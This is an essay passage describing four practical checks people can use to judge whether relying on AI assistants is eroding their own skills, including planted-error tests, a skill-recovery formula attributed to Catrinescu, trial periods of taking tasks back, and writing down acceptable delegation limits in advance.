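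Planting errors tests more directly whether the person can still judge the work. A friend who is good with money could change 20 items in the assistant's monthly budget and count how many the person catches. The friend must be skilled enough to invent realistic mistakes, and must correct any that the person misses. A test this small is also imprecise, since someone who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. People who know that a test is coming also read more carefully than usual, so their score may be too high.

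The time needed to take a task back shows how long a bad arrangement would last. Catrinescu estimates it for a firm whose junior staff would have to become senior without AI:

years needed = (1/κ) × ln[(1 − *S*) / (1 − *S*min)]

*S* is a junior's present skill, *S*min is the skill a senior needs, and κ is how fast people learn. A κ of 0.2 a year and an *S*min of 0.9 reproduce Catrinescu's results. With these values, a junior with a skill of 0.73 needs about five years to reach senior level, and one with a skill of 0.39 needs about nine. In the main simulation, the average junior's skill drops from 0.73 to 0.39 between 2022 and 2035, while the firm's output barely falls.

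A person can measure how quickly they could go back to managing their own calendar by doing it for a month and noting when it runs smoothly again. This is much less disruptive if they try it before they have delegated everything else. Chin and colleagues similarly advise organizations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and to keep a fallback plan. A quick return shows that any loss from relying on AI would be easy to end, but it doesn't show whether there is a loss. The result also goes out of date if the people who would have helped have since delegated the same work.

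The last check is to answer the whole-package question before starting, by writing down which final arrangements would be acceptable. Chin and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their goals before using AI heavily and review them regularly without it. This takes perhaps half an hour. The person in the email story might have written that software could pay their bills but that they wanted to see every message from a friend. This would have given them a reason to hesitate at the third step, when the assistant offered to rank their messages.

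This is the only check of the four that covers the total amount of delegation, since the others examine one task at a time. But people may rule out an arrangement they would have loved, so the note should make them stop and think without binding them. They might also rewrite it to match what they are already doing, so it helps to give a copy to a friend who will ask about it.
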